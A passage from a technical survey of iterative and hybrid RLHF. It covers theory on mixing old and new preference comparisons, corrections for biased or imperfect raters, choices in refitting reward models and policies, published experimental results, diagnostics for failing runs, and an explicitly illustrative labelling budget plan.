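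A repair looks possible with two changes. The learner would use each old pair at most once in a refit, so that g could not exceed n0. The proof of Theorem 1 would also need a tighter bound on the sum of 1/(g + t) over the N steps. The paper bounds this sum by log N, but it is at most about log(1 + N/g), which is close to N/g when g is much larger than N. The tighter bound cancels the unwanted factor 1 + g/N. The theorem's bound would then depend on n0 through the sum in the linear calculation, and the saving would be real if the covered directions had many more than N old comparisons each. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) presented *Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment* again at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICLR, but the listing mentions no correction, and no repaired proof seems to be public.

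The paper's simulation, which used 500 possible responses, 100 features and 500 old pairs generated by the reference policy, gave more encouraging results. With g = 500, Bose and colleagues compared HPO with online methods at the same total number of comparisons, counting the old pairs in HPO's total. HPO had lower regret and a smaller shortfall, although offline methods trained on the same 500 pairs did poorly. The old pairs were therefore at least as useful to HPO as the first 500 comparisons were to the online methods that collected them. But the old and new labels came from the same simulated rater, and the learner updated after every five comparisons, so the experiment did not test a change of raters or a schedule with few rounds.

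### Hybrid reinforcement learning

Research on tasks with rewards and several steps has reached more secure results. Xie, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Finetuning*, consider a learner that can collect data with a reference policy or with any other policy. Suppose there are S situations, A actions and H steps, and the best policy reaches any situation and action at most C times as often as the reference policy does. Leaving out logarithms, using only the reference policy takes H³SC/ε² attempts to get within ε of the best policy, and exploring from scratch takes H³SA/ε². The paper proves that every algorithm needs at least about

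H³S·min(C, A)/ε²

attempts on some problem, so no mixture of the two methods improves on the better one in the worst case.

In the hard problems used in this proof, the best action is one of K actions, where K is the smaller of C and A, and the reference policy chooses among these K at random. Knowing the reference policy narrows the search to these K actions, but the learner must still try them all. The total in this result includes every attempt, even those made with the reference policy. A developer who already owns a dataset pays only for new comparisons, so old data can save money even where the theorem shows that it can't reduce the total number of attempts.

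Mixing does help if the reference policy is good only for the first h steps. The learner then explores the later steps online and uses the reference policy for the earlier ones. For small ε, this takes about

(H²hSC + (H − h)³SAC²)/ε²

attempts. With H = 20, h = 18, C = 2 and A = 100, the hybrid method needs about 17,600·S/ε² attempts and online exploration about 800,000·S/ε².

*Hybrid RL* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) shows that old data can also make learning computationally easier. Its algorithm, Hy-Q, refits on the old dataset and all the new experience at each step. The theory requires the old data to cover one good policy, but most of the data can come from worse ones. On Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which rewards are rare, Hy-Q used 100,000 old observations and learned almost ten times as fast as an online method designed for the game. Hy-Q still worked when half of the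 old data came from random play, while an offline method failed on every dataset.

*Reward-agnostic Fine-tuning* (2023) proved that a hybrid learner can improve on both the offline and online lower bounds when the numbers of situations and actions are finite. Tan, Fan and Wei (2024), in *Hybrid Reinforcement Learning Breaks Sample Size Barriers in Linear MDPs*, extend this to linear features. They divide the directions into a part that the old data cover and a part with d_on dimensions that they don't. For a single step, their bound on the average shortfall is of order

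c·√(d/n0) + √(d·d_on/N),

where c is larger when the old data cover their part unevenly. Unlike HPO's final bound, this one includes n0. With the 800,000 old comparisons from the first example, c = 8 and d_on = 2, so the two terms are 0.028 and 0.045. Their sum is 0.073, compared with 0.1 for online learning alone. But the theorem applies only when n0 and N are both at least of order d¹³H¹⁴, which is already ten trillion for ten features and one step.

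The paper's other algorithm first collects data in directions where the old dataset has little, without using rewards, and then applies a pessimistic offline method to all the data, old and new. This suits batches of comparisons because a developer with fixed features can plan the collection as a single round. In the ten-direction example, reducing the uncertainty in the two empty directions to 0.02 takes about 5,000 comparisons, 2,500 in each. Without old data, reaching that uncertainty in all ten directions would take 25,000. *Offline-to-Online Learning in Linear Bandits* (2026) describes a related method from 2025 for problems with scores. That method extends optimal experimental design to include the old data, and its regret is close to the best possible.

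### Raters of limited competence

Old labels may come from people who judged carelessly or wanted something different from what current users want. *Online Bandit Learning with Offline Preference Data for Improved RLHF* (Agnihotri, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2024) models both possibilities. The rater's weights are the true weights θ plus a normally distributed error with standard deviation s in each direction. The rater also multiplies every reward gap by a number b, which measures how deliberate the choices are. With a gap of 0.8 and no error in the weights, the rater prefers the better response 50% of the time if b = 0, 69% if b = 1 and 98% if b = 5.

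Their algorithm, warmPref-PS, uses the old comparisons to calculate a probability distribution over θ. It then chooses responses by probability matching and updates the distribution after each one. Its online feedback is a numerical score, for example from a reward model, so its guarantee doesn't directly cover a schedule for collecting human comparisons. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025) describes a successor, PSPL, that learns from comparisons of whole trajectories.

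In simulations with ten options, four features and 100 online trials, even five old comparisons from a mediocre rater (b = 5) reduced regret by 25–50%. The algorithm also beat the alternatives when the researchers gave it the wrong values of b or s, although its advantage shrank. The theorem is less informative than the experiments because, for ten options and 100 trials, it guarantees no reduction in the number of plausible options unless b is at least about 25, and the standard experiments used b = 10.

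The model also shows why a large dataset can be worth much less than its size suggests. More labels reveal the rater's weights ever more accurately, but those weights still differ from the true ones by about s. If each label is treated as a measurement with a noise variance of 1, n old comparisons in one direction are worth only

n/(1 + n·s²)

comparisons from current users. With s = 0.1, 100,000 old comparisons are worth about 100. In the first example, the amount left to learn would then be 55 instead of 19, and the regret bound would fall by a factor of 1.3 instead of 2.2.

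### Biased old data

Pooling old and new labels without such a correction can be worse than discarding the old ones. Suppose one type of response scored 0.3 higher than another in 100,000 old comparisons, but current users rate it 0.1 lower than the other. After 1,000 new comparisons, the pooled estimate of the gap is still about +0.296, and changing its sign would take about 300,000 new comparisons. The covariance matrix doesn't show this problem because it contains no labels. The risk is greatest when the old labels came from a different population or were collected under different instructions, as with the website votes that Anthropic and Meta used.

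If the old data are unbiased, a modest amount can remove most of the need to explore. According to *Best Arm Identification with Possibly Biased Offline Data* (2025), earlier work on choosing among K options showed that old data of order log N can reduce regret from order log N to a constant. Cheung and Lyu (2024), in *Leveraging (Biased) Information*, prove that a learner can't get such a benefit safely without knowing something about the bias. They compare two situations with identical old data, in which option 1 looks better than option 2. Option 1 really is better in the first situation, but option 2 has become better in the second. An algorithm that uses the old data to achieve much lower regret in the first situation must rarely test option 2, so in the second it can't discover that option 2 is now better, even with unlimited old data.

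The learner can do better if it knows a limit V on the difference between an option's old and new average scores. Cheung and Lyu's algorithm calculates two upper limits on each option's score. One uses only the new data. The other pools the old and new data and adds V times the old data's share of the total. The algorithm then picks the option whose smaller limit is highest. For an option with gap Δ and n old trials, the saving in the regret bound is

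n·Δ·(1 − ω/Δ)²,

where ω is V plus the amount by which the old data overrate the option. There is no saving if ω is at least Δ.

For example, let Δ = 0.2, N = 10,000 and n = 200. Ignoring constants, the regret from this option is 46 without old data. If the old data are in fact unbiased, the regret falls to 6 when V = 0, to 24 when V = 0.05 and to 36 when V = 0.1. If V = 0.05 and the old data underrate this poor option by 0.05, ω is zero and the saving is as large as with V = 0, because bias in that direction helps the learner drop the option sooner. The paper's lower bound nearly matches these savings. In the worst case, old data help only if V is below about √(K/N), which is 0.03 for ten options and 10,000 trials.

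A developer can estimate the bias by asking current annotators to relabel old pairs. For one type of pair with a small reward gap, 1,000 new labels would cost $3,500. With them, the developer can estimate the share of wins to within about three percentage points, and so the reward gap to within about 0.13, which is precise enough to detect the change of 0.4 in the example above. Estimating the gap to within 0.03 would take about 18,000 labels, more than the whole online budget of 10,000.

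## Refitting between rounds, experimental results and signs of failure

After each round, the developer uses the new labels to train the policies that will generate the next round's responses. This involves several choices that the theorems mostly assume away, such as how much weight to give old comparisons, which model to start training from and which saved models to keep.

### Which comparisons to fit

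The reward model is usually fit to the data from all rounds, as Anthropic and Meta did. If three rounds are equally large and equally informative, fitting only the newest one triples the variance of the estimated rewards. With a KL penalty, the policy's shortfall is proportional to the squared error in those estimates, so the shortfall roughly triples too.

The case for using only recent comparisons is stronger when training the policy, as Meta did for Llama 3, because the current policy may rarely write the responses from two rounds ago. The risk is that the policy forgets a skill, as Llama 2 did with rhyming poems.

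A developer can also keep the old comparisons but give them less weight. By the earlier formula for imperfect raters, each of n old comparisons in one direction should count for 1/(1 + n·s²) of a new one, where s is the typical error in the old raters' weights. Since s is rarely known and n differs between directions, a practical method is to hold back 1,000 of the newest comparisons and fit the reward model four times, weighting the old data at 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. The developer then keeps the version that gives the held-back labels the highest probability.

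### Where training starts and what it is penalised against

A refit can start from the reference policy or continue from the last round's model. Anthropic restarted, and so did Xiong and colleagues in their experiments. Restarting keeps a policy from inheriting problems from an earlier round, such as padded answers. Continuing takes less compute. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Workflow*, continued from the previous model and report that this halved the training time without hurting performance. For three rounds of 20,000 comparisons, restarting on all the data means training on 20,000, then 40,000, then 60,000, or 120,000 in total. Continuing on only the newest batch would take 60,000, which matches the reported saving, although their algorithm as written refits to all past data.

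The choice of reference policy for the KL penalty is separate, and it changes what the developer is optimising. If the reference moves to the latest policy after each round, the Gibbs policies multiply:

π1 ∝ π0·exp(r1/η), and π2 ∝ π1·exp(r2/η) = π0·exp((r1 + r2)/η).

If the estimated rewards stay about the same, R rounds with weight η therefore give the same policy as a single round with weight η/R. In the example of South Africa's president with η = 1, the probability of the Ramaphosa answer rises from 0.30 to 0.49, 0.68 and 0.83 over three rounds. With a fixed reference, it rises to 0.49 in the first round and stays there. A developer who wants to move the reference without weakening the overall penalty can use a weight of R·η in each round.

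Dong and colleagues kept the original reference, as did Xiong and colleagues, but a moving reference can make training more stable. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, trained a model on mathematics problems with DPO while constantly generating new responses. With a fixed reference, the responses were more likely to collapse to a very short length, and when they did, the reward on held-out problems fell. Short answers were more often correct early in training, so the model learned to be brief instead of learning to solve the problems. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues kept the reference fixed when they trained on ordinary chat prompts.

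### Choosing a checkpoint

Validation loss on held-out comparisons is a poor guide to which checkpoint to keep. Xiong and colleagues found that the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss usually did not have the highest reward, which could come after two or three passes through the data. They used their labelling model to choose the checkpoint for the DPO baseline, which made the baseline stronger. Lanchantin and colleagues chose checkpoints by reward on 470 held-out prompts, adjusting the reward for length because their reward model favoured long answers.

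Human comparisons are the best test but are too expensive to use on every checkpoint. Picking the checkpoint with the highest measured win rate also tends to overstate how good it is. If ten checkpoints are equally good and each measured win rate has a standard error of two percentage points, the highest will be about three points too high on average. It is better to shortlist two or three checkpoints with a length-adjusted reward, have people choose among those, and measure the winner again on new prompts.

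### Cheaper refits

Refitting a reward model to all past data after every comparison soon becomes expensive. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient Online RLHF with One-Pass Reward Modeling*, give an update that uses each comparison once and then discards it. The learner stores only the current weights θ and the weighted covariance matrix described earlier, here called H. For a new comparison with feature difference z:

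1. Calculate p, the predicted chance that the first response wins, and the gradient g = (p − y)·z, where y is 1 if it did win and 0 otherwise.
2. Add k·p(1 − p)·zzᵀ to H to get a temporary matrix H̃, where k is the step size.
3. Replace θ with θ − k·H̃⁻¹g, and if the result is longer than the model allows, project it back.
4. Recalculate p with the new θ and add p(1 − p)·zzᵀ to H.

Suppose z has length 1, H is 20 in the direction of z, and the predicted reward gap is 0.8. If the annotator prefers the other response and k = 1, the estimated gap falls by 0.034. If H is 2,000, it falls by only 0.0003, because the data already determine the gap well. The computation needed for an update doesn't grow with the number of past comparisons, and the guaranteed error is of the same order as that of a full refit, or smaller.

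Li and colleagues tested the method by choosing 6,400 comparisons from a labeled dataset. With features from Llama-3-8B, the one-pass reward model predicted 70.4% of held-out labels after 1,489 seconds of training, compared with 69.8% after 4,982 seconds for the standard fit. With Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 67.1% after 1,325 seconds and 67.3% after 4,701. The accuracies are about equal given the variation between runs, and the one-pass training was more than three times as fast.

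How much this saves depends on the schedule. For 60,000 comparisons in three equal rounds, a developer who refits to everything processes 120,000 comparisons instead of 60,000, and the extra processing is rarely a large part of the cost. With 800,000 old comparisons as well, refitting to everything means processing 2.5 million instead of 860,000. The theory also requires fixed features, because H has no meaning once the features change. A developer who has discarded the comparisons can't later refit without those from a careless group of annotators.

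*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) proposes HyPO (not the HPO of the previous section), a refit that needs new responses but no new labels. It addresses a weakness of DPO, whose loss controls the policy only on responses in the dataset. Suppose the reference policy produces only two responses, η = 0.1, and DPO makes the implied reward of both 0.02 too low. The difference between the two rewards is still correct, so the error can't be detected from the labels. But both probabilities are e^(−0.2) ≈ 0.82 times what they should be, and the missing 18% goes to responses that the reference policy never produces.

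HyPO therefore samples responses from the current policy during training and penalises their KL divergence from the reference policy. In a test on summarising online posts with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, DPO reached a KL divergence of 69, although the summaries were at most 53 tokens long. HyPO reduced this to 49 and raised the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 44% to 50.5%. HyPO also drifted less than DPO when Song and colleagues trained for five passes through the data. On general chat, its gains over DPO were smaller, and on one of two benchmarks it only matched the starting model. The method can't correct a mistaken preference, but it is a safeguard that needs few extra resources when the next batch of labels is weeks away.

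### New labels or repeated training?

Xiong and colleagues (2023) compared schedules with the same total number of labels. They started from a 3-billion-parameter model and used prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness data. The reward model UltraRM-13B supplied all the labels and the final score, which they call the gold reward. They gave the offline methods 77,000 old comparisons. For the hybrid method, they used 25,000 old comparisons in the first of its three iterations and collected 52,000 new ones for the other two, comparing responses from the latest policy with responses from the initial model.

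| Method | New labels | Gold reward | Gold reward, other prompts | GPT-4 score against DPO | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 2.15 | 1.71 | – | 241 |
| Rejection sampling, one step | 0 | 2.25 | 1.89 | 53% | 275 |
| Rejection sampling, three steps | 0 | 2.59 | 2.41 | 57% | 240 |
| Hybrid DPO, three iterations | 52,000 | 2.67 | 2.46 | 65% | 263 |

In the rejection-sampling methods, a reward model fitted to the old labels also labels new responses. The three-step version lowers the KL weight from 0.5 to 0.3 and then to 0.1.

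The hybrid method beat DPO by 0.52, but the three-step method gained 0.44 of that without any new labels. Most of its gain (0.34) came from going from one step to three. Repeated training on fresh responses therefore accounts for much of the improvement that might otherwise be attributed to new labels. The remaining 0.08 is hard to interpret because the paper gives no error bars for it, and because UltraRM-13B tends to favour long answers and the hybrid model's were 10% longer than the three-step model's. GPT-4 preferred the hybrid model by a wider margin, but with 100 prompts, the difference between 65% and 57% has a standard error of about five points.

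The 0.08 difference doesn't isolate the value of new labels, because the two methods also train differently. The old comparisons also came from a model much like the starting one, with the same labeller throughout. Fresh labels should be worth more when the old data come from other models or other people, because a reward model can't correct its own errors. A cleaner test would run the hybrid method twice, once with 52,000 real labels and once with labels from a reward model fitted to the 25,000 old ones.

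Dong and colleagues turned the approach into a public recipe for LLaMA-3-8B, with three rounds of 20,000 prompts. In each round, the current policy writes several responses to each prompt, half at temperature 1.0 and half at 0.7. A reward model picks the best and the worst to form a pair. The developers drop pairs whose responses are identical, then run DPO with η = 0.1 and the original reference policy.

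| Model | AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted | Arena-Hard | GSM8K (school mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 10.2 | 5.6 | 74.2 |
| Offline DPO | 22.5 | 22.4 | 79.8 |
| Three rounds | 31.3 | 29.1 | 80.7 |
| Three rounds, UltraRM-13B as labeller | 20.7 | 24.3 | 78.9 |

Three rounds did clearly better than offline DPO on the two chat benchmarks, though Dong and colleagues didn't use the same number of labels for both methods. The last row may be more useful for planning because it shows that the same recipe with a different labeller scored below offline DPO on AlpacaEval 2. The choice of labeller therefore mattered at least as much as the choice between offline and iterative training.

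### How often the policy has to change

Lanchantin and colleagues tested update frequency more directly by training Llama-3.1-8B with DPO and varying how often they replaced the model that wrote the responses with the latest version. They used a program to check the final answers in mathematics and a reward model, Athene-RM-8B, to score the chat responses, with no human labels.

| Response-writing model updated | MATH500 | AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted | Arena-Hard |
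|---|---|---|---|
| (before training) | 47.4 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Never | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Every 100 steps | 58.9 | – | – |
| Every 10 steps | 57.2 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Every 5 steps | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Every step | 58.7 | 83.1 | 50.4 |

On mathematics, updating every 100 steps worked as well as updating every step. At 64 prompts per step, that is one update per 6,400 prompts, more than Anthropic collected in a week of its online stage. The comparison with offline training is harder to interpret because the reference policy changed in every mathematics run except the offline one, which therefore had a stronger KL penalty.

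All the chat runs kept the reference fixed. Most of the gain on AlpacaEval 2 again came from updating at all, but on Arena-Hard, updating every ten steps scored seven points lower than updating every step. Updating every 100 steps was too unstable to use. There were only 1,000 chat prompts, at 32 per step, so 100 steps would have taken about three passes through the same prompts before the responses changed. This suggests limiting how long a policy trains on one batch, as well as choosing the batch size.

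The results are encouraging for large batches, but they don't show how many rounds of human labelling to buy. Lanchantin and colleagues don't report the total number of labels in each setting. Even the less frequent chat schedule, one update every ten steps, allows 150 updates in a run of 1,500 steps, far more than any annotation contract would cover. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* reported that shorter periods kept helping.

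*Demystifying Design Choices of Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Xie, Hu and colleagues, January 2026) models each training step as a round of a batched bandit problem. It reports experiments on three models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, trained on two sets of mathematics problems with checkable answers. Raising the batch from 32 problems to 128, with eight responses to each, changed test accuracy by −2 to +5 percentage points.

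The paper doesn't report whether the larger batches came with fewer updates. If the number of updates stayed the same, using four times as many labels improved results by at most five points. If the number of labels stayed the same, making a quarter as many updates did little or no harm. Either way, the results don't seem to have been very sensitive to batch size, but only the second case would be evidence about update frequency.

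Another of their experiments fixed the number of responses per step at 256. Test accuracy was 1 to 16 points higher with eight responses to each of 32 problems than with one response to each of 256 problems. This learner judges each response against the average for its problem, so it needs several responses per problem. Xie and colleagues also found that scores from earlier steps could replace up to seven of the eight responses when calculating that average, with no visible loss. Old labels can therefore still serve as a baseline even when the developer no longer trains on the responses.

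### Signs that a run is failing

The most serious failure is a reward that keeps rising while people stop preferring the new policy. The developer can detect this by comparing the reward model's predicted win rate with annotators' actual preferences on held-out prompts. If the reward model predicts 69% and people prefer the new policy in 55% of 625 comparisons, the difference is about seven standard errors. The developer should then go back to an earlier checkpoint, raise η, and collect the next labels on responses that the reward model overrates. A benchmark score can also rise while the model gets worse at other tasks. Dong and colleagues raised their AlpacaEval 2 score to 44.8, but results on academic tests dropped significantly. They instead released a model with a lower AlpacaEval 2 score, after people had checked its answers to a random set of prompts.

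Growth in response length is easier to see. In the experiment by Xiong and colleagues, the average response grew from 161 to 243 to 263 over three iterations. In a larger experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model, the final policy won 30.5% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, but only 24.2% after adjustment for length. Longer answers can be better answers, so the developer should check the win rate among pairs of similar length before treating growth as a fault. One remedy is to subtract a length penalty from the reward when choosing pairs. Dong and colleagues subtracted 0.001 per character, which cut the average length from 656 to 382. The length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 31.3 to 38.1, but the Arena-Hard score fell from 29.1 to 22.1. They suspect that Arena-Hard favours long answers.

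Responses may also become too similar. Lanchantin and colleagues tracked the entropy of the next-token distribution, which is low when the model nearly always picks the same token. Entropy fell sharply on mathematics in every run that generated new responses, and fell less on chat. Similar responses make labels less informative, since halving the length of the feature difference z cuts the information in a label to about a quarter. Adding an entropy bonus to the training loss didn't reliably keep entropy stable. Developers collecting comparisons can instead make the two responses differ by using the substitutes for an exploring policy described earlier.

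If old data dominate the refit, the reward model will predict old held-out labels well and new ones badly. With 800,000 old comparisons and 20,000 new ones, only 2.4% of the training examples are new. A simple check is to fit a second reward model to the new comparisons alone. If this model predicts new held-out labels better than the one fitted to all the comparisons, the old comparisons need less weight.

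Changes among annotators can look like changes in the policy. If agreement falls, the new group of annotators may be less careful, or the responses may have become harder to tell apart, as they did for Llama 2. The developer can distinguish these causes by including the same 1,000 pairs in every round. If the first group preferred the longer response in 55% of them and the second group in 62%, the groups probably apply different standards, because the standard error of the difference is at most about 2.2 points. Clearer instructions may solve the problem. Otherwise, the reward model can include a separate adjustment for each group, though someone still has to decide which group's standard the policy should follow.

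Training can also damage abilities that the comparisons don't cover. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained only on chat prompts, accuracy on MATH500 fell from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on chat and mathematics together raised accuracy to 57.3% and gave slightly higher chat scores than training on chat alone. Including prompts with checkable answers can prevent this damage, and these prompts need no annotators. Lanchantin and colleagues also reduced sudden divergence during DPO by increasing epsilon, a small constant in the Adam optimiser that prevents large steps when the gradient is close to zero.

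### A stopping rule

After each round, people compare the new policy with the best earlier one on prompts that the developer hasn't used before. The developer chooses in advance the smallest win rate that would justify another round, for example 53%, and stops if the measured win rate plus two standard errors is below it. This rule assumes that the next round won't gain more than the last one, which is reasonable if the sampling method stays the same and none of the failures above has occurred. If one has, the developer should fix it and repeat the test before deciding.

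The test needs enough comparisons to give a clear result. With 625 comparisons, the standard error is two points. Even a policy no better than its predecessor would usually have an upper limit of about 54%, so the developer would keep buying rounds. With 2,500 comparisons, the standard error is one point, and the developer would stop at any result below 51%. At $3.50 each, 2,500 comparisons cost $8,750.

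### An illustrative plan for 60,000 labels

The following plan is a made-up example, and its sizes come from judgement rather than a theorem. A developer has 100,000 old comparisons and can buy 60,000 new labels, including those for testing.

| Round | New pairs | Repeated pairs | Test of the new policy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,000 | 1,000 | 2,500 | 11,500 |
| 2 | 17,000 | 1,000 | 2,500 | 20,500 |
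| 3 | 24,500 | 1,000 | 2,500 | 28,000 |

The first round is small because it is the most likely to reveal unclear instructions or a fault in the pipeline. The last round is large because its responses come from a policy close to the final one. At the illustrative prices used earlier, the labels cost $210,000 and the three rounds another $120,000. The same money would buy about 83,000 labels in a single round, so the plan is worthwhile only if spreading the labels over three rounds makes each one about 1.4 times as useful.

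Before the first round, the developer audits the old dataset and trains a first policy on it, using pessimism. The repeated pairs come from this dataset, so the first round's labels also show how far current annotators differ from those who labeled the old dataset. Each round then goes as follows.

1. Generate a large pool of candidate pairs. In half of them, the current policy's response faces one from the reference policy. The other half pair the best and worst of eight responses from the current policy.
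2. Choose the new pairs from this pool with the greedy procedure for spreading a batch, and mix in the repeated pairs.
3. Hold back 1,000 of the new comparisons and use them to choose the weight of the old data. Then fit the reward model to all the other comparisons.
4. Train the policy from the original reference policy with η = 0.1, and shortlist checkpoints by length-adjusted reward.
5. Check length, diversity, the repeated pairs and a set of problems with known answers. If these look sound, run the 2,500-comparison test.

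Suppose the new policy wins 60% of its test pairs after the first round, so the developer continues. After the second round, it wins 54%, but its answers are a quarter longer, and it wins only 50% of the 625 test pairs whose answers are similar in length. The developer should then add a length penalty, retrain on the comparisons already collected and test again. The extra test uses 2,500 labels planned for new pairs in the third round. If the retrained policy wins 50.5%, the upper limit on its win rate is 52.5%, and the developer stops if there are no other warning signs. Cancelling the rest of the third round saves 25,500 labels and the round's fixed cost, about $129,000 in total.
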